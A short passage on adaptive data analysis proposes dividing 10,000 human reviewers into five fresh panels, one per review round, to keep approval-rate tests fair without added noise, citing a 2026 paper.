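A project with only a few rounds of review can avoid most of this. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) finds that the best safeguard depends largely on how many times the analyst revises the questions based on earlier answers, and that splitting the data can work well when that number is small. A gateway could divide 10,000 reviewers into five panels of 2,000 and use a new panel for each round. Each approval rate would have a sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points and would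 remain a fair test without added noise. The solver would also see each panel's verdict after the round and learn a little more about what people like.
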